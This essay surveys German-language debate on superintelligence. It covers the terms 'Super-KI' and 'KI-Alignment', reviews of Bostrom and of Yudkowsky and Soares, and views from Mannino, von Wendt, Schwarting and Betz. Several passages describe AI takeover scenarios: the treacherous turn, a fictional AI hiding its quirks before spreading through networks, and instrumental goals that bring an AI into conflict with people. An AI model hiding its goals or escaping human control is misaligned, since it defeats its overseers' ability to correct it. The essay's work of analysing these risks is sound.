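As of 2026, Droemer sells the German edition of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* under its English title. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems. Droemer recommends the book to readers of Bostrom and Tegmark in a blurb that opens with the question "Überleben wir die Superintelligenz?" (Will we survive superintelligence?). The blurb uses the half-German, half-English term "KI-Alignment" for the technical problem, without explanation.

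### German usage in 2025 and 2026

The German press now also uses "Super-KI", a shorter alternative to "Superintelligenz". In *Wenn es jemand baut, sterben alle*, the Stuttgarter Zeitung used the term in a headline of 12 September 2026 about whether a "Super-KI" will lead to the end of humanity. The shorter term fits a headline better and, unlike Bostrom's term, can refer only to a machine.

Writers who keep the word "Superintelligenz" have mostly narrowed it in the same way. In an October 2025 interview by the American journalist Lee Fang, transcribed in German in *Forscher warnt*, Soares defines it as AI that is better than people at every mental task. Bostrom requires only superiority in virtually all domains, so his definition could include an AI that was far ahead of people in science, strategy and persuasion but worse at writing poems. Soares's would exclude it. The transcript is translated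 from spoken English and comes with a warning that it may not be exact, so "jeder" (every) may partly reflect offhand phrasing or inexact translation.

Axel Fersen's definition in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (2026) is closer to Bostrom's. Writing on 31 October for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a political circle named after a Social Democratic politician, Fersen defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical system that clearly surpasses people "in nahezu allen kognitiven Aufgaben" (in almost all cognitive tasks). This keeps Bostrom's "virtually all" and the large margin, and limits the comparison to thinking. It is narrower only in using "System" where Bostrom has "intellect". The essay's subtitle uses "Super-KI", so German writers can evidently use the two terms side by side.

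Two weeks after the Stuttgart headline, the Catholic news agency KNA published *Maschine gegen Mensch*, Vera Linß's (2026) review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Linß puts "Superintelligenz" in quotation marks and does not define it. She also puts the English term "AI-Alignment" in quotation marks, but explains it as the question of how to "ausrichten" AI "im Sinne des Menschen" (orient AI in line with what people want). "Ausrichten" means pointing something, such as an antenna, in a direction, and lacks the sense of mutual adjustment in Mania's "abstimmen". Linß evidently expected her readers to know roughly what a superintelligence is but to need help with alignment.

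"Alignment" and "Kontrollproblem" cover different ground, so the first has not simply replaced the second. Alignment corresponds mainly to motivation selection, one of Bostrom's two approaches to the control problem. A perfectly confined AI with hostile goals would be under control without being aligned. The German writers of 2026 still use "Kontrolle" for the wider concern, usually as part of another expression. The subtitle of Linß's review warns of "Kontrollverlust" (loss of control). Fersen describes Bostrom's control problem in ordinary German, without the technical noun. He criticises the plan to build a powerful AI as protection against an enemy's, because it presupposes that one's own system will stay reliably "unter menschlicher Kontrolle" (under human control). He argues that being able to beat an opponent is a different property from being controllable.

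Soares's interview suggests one reason why "Saat-KI" may have faded from the public debate. The worry he describes begins with unwanted drives that appear during training, before any system rewrites itself. He says developers grow today's AI systems by training them on large amounts of data rather than building them piece by piece, and that they understand the training process but not the resulting system. The transcript's word for "grown" is "gezüchtet" (bred or cultivated), and the image of a seed would suit such systems too.

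The treacherous turn also appears in the German debate of 2026, but without a German name. Linß conveys the idea in ordinary words when she retells the story of Sable, a fictional AI model in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable first develops its peculiarities "im Verborgenen" (in hiding) and spreads through company networks once its developers have released it.

None of these texts comes from a ministry or a parliament, and official usage may differ. Lawmakers and regulators have to define their terms, so a Bundestag paper that used "Superintelligenz" would be better evidence of a settled meaning than a headline.

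## How German-language reviewers and philosophers judged the book

No German newspaper review from 2014 or 2015 has been found, so we don't know how the first critics judged Strasser's translation. The papers probably reviewed it, since it was a Suhrkamp translation of a New York Times bestseller. Any reviews could be sought in their archives and on Perlentaucher, a website that summarizes German book reviews. The known verdicts come from philosophers, campaigners and a novelist, most of whom used the English edition or discussed superintelligence without reviewing the book.

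Richard David Precht and Julian Nida-Rümelin are two of the best-known German philosophers writing on AI, but no direct discussion of the book by either has turned up. Precht's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020) and Nida-Rümelin's *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018, with Nathalie Weidenfeld) are the most likely places to find one.

### Two academic reviews

Paul Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, reviewed the English edition in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, written in English for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2015. He thought Bostrom succeeded in showing credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. He found the book easy to read for people with some training in philosophy, and he and a colleague planned to teach a course from it, one chapter a week.

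Thorn's main criticism is about what an AI should believe. When Bostrom's ideal agent learns some evidence E, it changes the probability of each hypothesis H to P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Under certain conditions, agents with moderately different starting probabilities end up with nearly the same beliefs once they have seen enough evidence. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving an AI sound standards of belief may be easier than giving it the right goals. Thorn replies that somebody still has to specify when the AI may treat a proposition as evident, and he thinks Bostrom overlooked this. An AI that accepts whatever its camera shows could apply the formula correctly and still be misled by a photograph held in front of the lens.

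The gap also affects one of Bostrom's proposals for choosing goals, letting the AI work out what people would want if they were cleverer, better informed and more like the people they wish to be. Thorn notes that an AI with faulty standards of belief would get this wrong too. Both points make the control problem harder, so they support Bostrom's conclusion. Thorn also considers the opposite complaint, that Bostrom exaggerates how hard it is to make an AI safe. He answers that the probabilities are difficult to judge and the stakes tremendous. This is a reason for caution but does not show that the probability is high.

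Rosengrün is the only known reviewer to judge Strasser's work as a Bostrom translator, though he was reviewing the 2018 essay collection. He calls the translation imprecise in many places and objects to "Technologie" for "technology", preferring "Technik". His worst example is a passage where Bostrom writes that the discovery of nuclear weapons could have ended civilisation if they had not needed a rare and expensive ingredient. In the German, this lucky fact saved us "vor der Atombombe" (from the atomic bomb), which sounds cynical after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is the same kind of slip as the missing "not" in chapter 1 of *Superintelligenz*, but two such errors in two books are too few to judge either translation as a whole.

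### The case for taking the risk seriously

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al. 2015), a discussion paper of the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation), is the fullest German statement of the case. Four of its six authors worked for the foundation, and another was Thomas Metzinger, professor of philosophy at Mainz. The paper cites page 117 of Bostrom's book for the treacherous turn. In Suhrkamp's 2020 printing, that page comes well before the chapters on goals and doom, so the citation is almost certainly to the English edition.

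The paper follows Bostrom on goals and spends more time on why machines might overtake people. Microprocessors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, a computer can be as large as a factory hall, and anyone can copy or edit software. The paper also lists advantages the brain still had in 2015: it used less energy, withstood physical damage better and kept working when parts of it failed. None of these is an obvious barrier to superintelligence, since a machine could lack all three and still be more intelligent than the people who built it.

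Some critics say that giving an AI human values would enslave it. Mannino and colleagues answer that this wrongly assumes the AI had a "true" goal before anybody built it. Whoever makes an intelligence shapes its goals, as parents inevitably shape their children's. The answer works better for giving an AI its first goals than for correcting them later, because by then the AI has goals that its makers want to change.

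Their practical conclusion rests on the rule that expensive precautions are worthwhile even against an unlikely danger if enough is at stake. They think it defensible to rank the long-term risks of AI research above global warming, a more cautious version of the comparison in Suhrkamp's first blurb. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The rule therefore requires a probability that is not extremely small and some reason to think the precautions would reduce it. To support the probability, they rely partly on expert surveys that Bostrom himself thought might be unrepresentative. They recommend funding for safety research and international cooperation but do not estimate how much either would help.

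Rosengrün dislikes this whole way of reasoning. In one essay, Bostrom recommends "Maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an "ok" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Rosengrün sees this as a naive utilitarianism that tries to put numbers on every moral question and loses touch with moral reality. He contrasts Maxipok, which Bostrom calls a rule of thumb, with the philosopher Hans Jonas's categorical demand that people act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth.

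The objection is strong where Bostrom compares the value of different lives or asks how much people today should give up for a slightly safer future. It does little to weaken the central argument of *Superintelligenz*, because no calculation of utility is needed to see that an AI takeover that ended human life would violate Jonas's imperative.

By 2024 the debate had moved on to systems that people were using. That March, Reinhard Heil interviewed Karl von Wendt for TATuP, a German journal of technology assessment. Von Wendt, who writes science fiction as Karl Olsberg, earned a doctorate on AI in 1988. Heil asked him about the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who sees mostly wild speculation based on doubtful studies, and the columnist Sascha Lobo, who suspects that AI companies like to talk about distant dangers because it distracts from present ones. Von Wendt shares some of the mistrust of company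 bosses, but he points out that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give the same warning, and he would rather discuss the arguments than anyone's motives.

Heil also asked whether Bostrom's unstoppable paperclip-making AI belongs to science fiction. Von Wendt called the example deliberately exaggerated but defended the reasoning with a comparison from economics. When people hire a builder, he argued, they struggle to say exactly what they want, the builder has other interests, and defects may take years to appear. He expects all three problems to be worse with an AI, because people understand it less well than they understand a builder and cannot take it to court. He thinks that once an AI can plan and its picture of the world includes itself, Bostrom's instrumental goals will almost inevitably bring it into conflict with people.

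Von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in this sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. AI systems have since become much better at working alone, so a sceptic can no longer dismiss the argument by saying that AI only answers questions. Carrying out an assigned task is still far from planning to escape human control, however.

Von Wendt is less convincing when he claims that such an AI would be extremely unlikely to do what people want. Mannino and colleagues similarly call human moral goals a tiny subset of all possible goals. That would settle the matter only if developers chose goals at random, which they do not. Von Wendt has a better argument in a remark he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if the description of a goal leaves out something people care about, the AI may push that variable to an extreme.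 This requires only that the people who write the goal overlook something. His example is carbon dioxide, which nobody knew to be critical when industrialisation began.

### Does the objection from consciousness reach the argument?

Several German critics approach superintelligence through the philosophy of mind. Gregor Betz's argument map separates the premises, which makes it useful for testing what such criticism can achieve. Betz drew it up at KIT for a seminar in the summer of 2017. Koch (2017), in *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, describes the seminar as a joint course of KIT's institutes for theoretical computer science and philosophy. The seminar covered Bostrom's book in fourteen topics, including whether extinction scenarios are the "default" (the seminar plan uses the English word) and whether simulated brains can suffer.

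Betz's map also separates these questions and does not include consciousness. The takeover claim rests on the premises about capability, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and on an argument that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century.

The best case for the objection draws on John Searle's biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, produced by its physical processes. On this view, a program that imitates those processes would not produce experience, just as a computer model of a storm does not make anything wet. A short German monograph on Bostrom's superintelligence, whose author and year remain unidentified, evidently makes this case. In the chapter headings, the author calls Bostrom's picture of human and machine reductionist, sets his concept of superintelligence against biological naturalism, and asks whether it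 is an unattainable dream or nightmare. A critic can then argue that a machine without experience cannot want anything, and so has no goal to fight for.

In Bostrom's argument, however, a system has a goal if it reliably chooses, across many situations, the actions that lead to a certain result. It doesn't need to feel a desire, just as a chess program protects its king without caring about it. To rule out the takeover, the critic would have to show that some ability the system needs, such as planning or persuading people, is impossible without experience. The critic would then be disputing the premise about capability, and would have to name the tasks that a machine without consciousness must fail at. Mannino and colleagues define superintelligence by performance and state that this definition leaves open whether such a system is conscious.

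The objection is much stronger against Bostrom's essay on whether we live in a computer simulation. As Rosengrün notes, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and presents this as fairly uncontroversial. He does not explain why such consciousness would be the same as ours, although the essay depends on it. If simulated people have no experiences, we are not simulated, because we do have experiences. The comparable passages in *Superintelligenz* are those on mind crime, since an AI can wrong the minds it simulates only if they can suffer.

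Metzinger's conditions for suffering, which the 2015 paper sets out, require more than intelligence. A machine would need consciousness, a conscious model of itself, and the ability to represent frustrated preferences within that model. It would also have to experience the model as inescapably real, so that it could not help identifying with it. Mannino and colleagues report fairly solid agreement among experts that machines could in principle be conscious, at least if their hardware were organised like a brain, but more disagreement about whether a pure simulation could be. They want ethics committees to oversee research on self-improving, brain-like AI that would probably be able to suffer. A follower of Searle could support that, because Searle objects to the idea that a program alone is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it.

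### Intelligence, morality and autonomy

The broadest philosophical criticism is in Schwarting's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from Leuphana University in Lüneburg. It discusses superintelligence through the work of I. J. Good, the mathematician Vernor Vinge and the philosopher David Chalmers. That discussion does not include Bostrom, so the criticism applies to his book only where he shares their assumptions.

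Schwarting argues that the expected singularity rests on three assumptions. There must be an AI as intelligent as humans, it must be able to keep improving itself while its hardware speeds up, and neither resources nor physics may limit this process. He notes that many experts already reject the first assumption, and he disagrees with Chalmers, who thought a singularity was certainly not out of the question. Bostrom's argument needs only a weaker version of the third assumption. Physics surely limits how intelligent a machine can be, but that limit would protect people only if it were close to the human level.

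Schwarting has doubts because, in his view, algorithms fully determine what an AI does, and he questions whether AI can ever understand the meaning of the symbols it processes. But a fully determined system can still be powerful or dangerous, and another part of his analysis supports Bostrom. He borrows the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial machines, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-trivial ones, whose rules change with their history. Learning systems are non-trivial, so nobody can work out their rules from past behaviour or be sure that they will respond the same way next time. A series of good test results therefore does not prove that an AI is safe.

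Schwarting comes closest to contradicting the orthogonality thesis in his chapter on theories of intelligence. The psychologist Howard Gardner considered adding a moral intelligence to his list of intelligences but decided that morality belongs to personality. Schwarting doubts this and thinks that the capacity to give oneself moral laws, in Kant's sense, and reflection on the golden rule are part of intelligence. If he is right, a being without moral judgement would not be fully intelligent, and Bostrom's ruthless superintelligence would be a contradiction in terms.

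This argument works only by redefining "intelligence". Schwarting also quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and Mannino and colleagues use nearly the same definition. A system could have a great deal of that ability and no moral judgement, and refusing to call it intelligent would not make it less dangerous. Schwarting himself thinks an algorithmic AI can never meet the conditions for moral behaviour, which include a will of its own, but that would give people less reason to trust a powerful one.

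Schwarting's main worry is that AI, itself a product of the Enlightenment, will undermine the Enlightenment's values by leading people back into "selbstverschuldete Unmündigkeit", Kant's phrase for self-inflicted immaturity. People would hand their decisions to a technology that, in his view, cannot be autonomous, leaving no one legally responsible. His case studies are AI in nursing care and in weapons, neither of which requires a superintelligence. His fear is compatible with Bostrom's, which is that an AI would take control against people's will. A society used to leaving decisions to machines might be slower to notice such a takeover.

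### Research or restraint

Those who accept the danger disagree about what to do. Betz's map includes an argument from Bostrom's book for starting research on superintelligence early. According to this argument, society will take the prospect seriously, and so prepare seriously, only once a large research effort is under way. An early effort would also take longer to succeed because it would have less technology to build on, leaving more time to prepare. The opposing argument is Bostrom's principle that dangerous technologies should be held back and protective ones sped up. In Betz's reconstruction, it is unclear what that principle implies for enhancing human intelligence, which could lead to superintelligence but could also help people solve the control problem first.

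In 2015 Mannino and colleagues opposed a ban on risky AI research because it would drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. They proposed an international collaboration modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and wanted funders to require safety precautions. By the time of von Wendt's interview, the large research effort was well under way, so an argument for starting early was no longer of much use. He described the effort as a race across a minefield.

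Von Wendt wants to halt development of general AI until people understand how to control it, and to put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He sees no danger that AlphaFold will ever acquire instrumental goals, and he thinks specialised systems could solve almost every scientific and social problem. The worry that research would move abroad applies to his moratorium as much as to a ban, but he still supports the moratorium because he thinks anything that slows the race helps.
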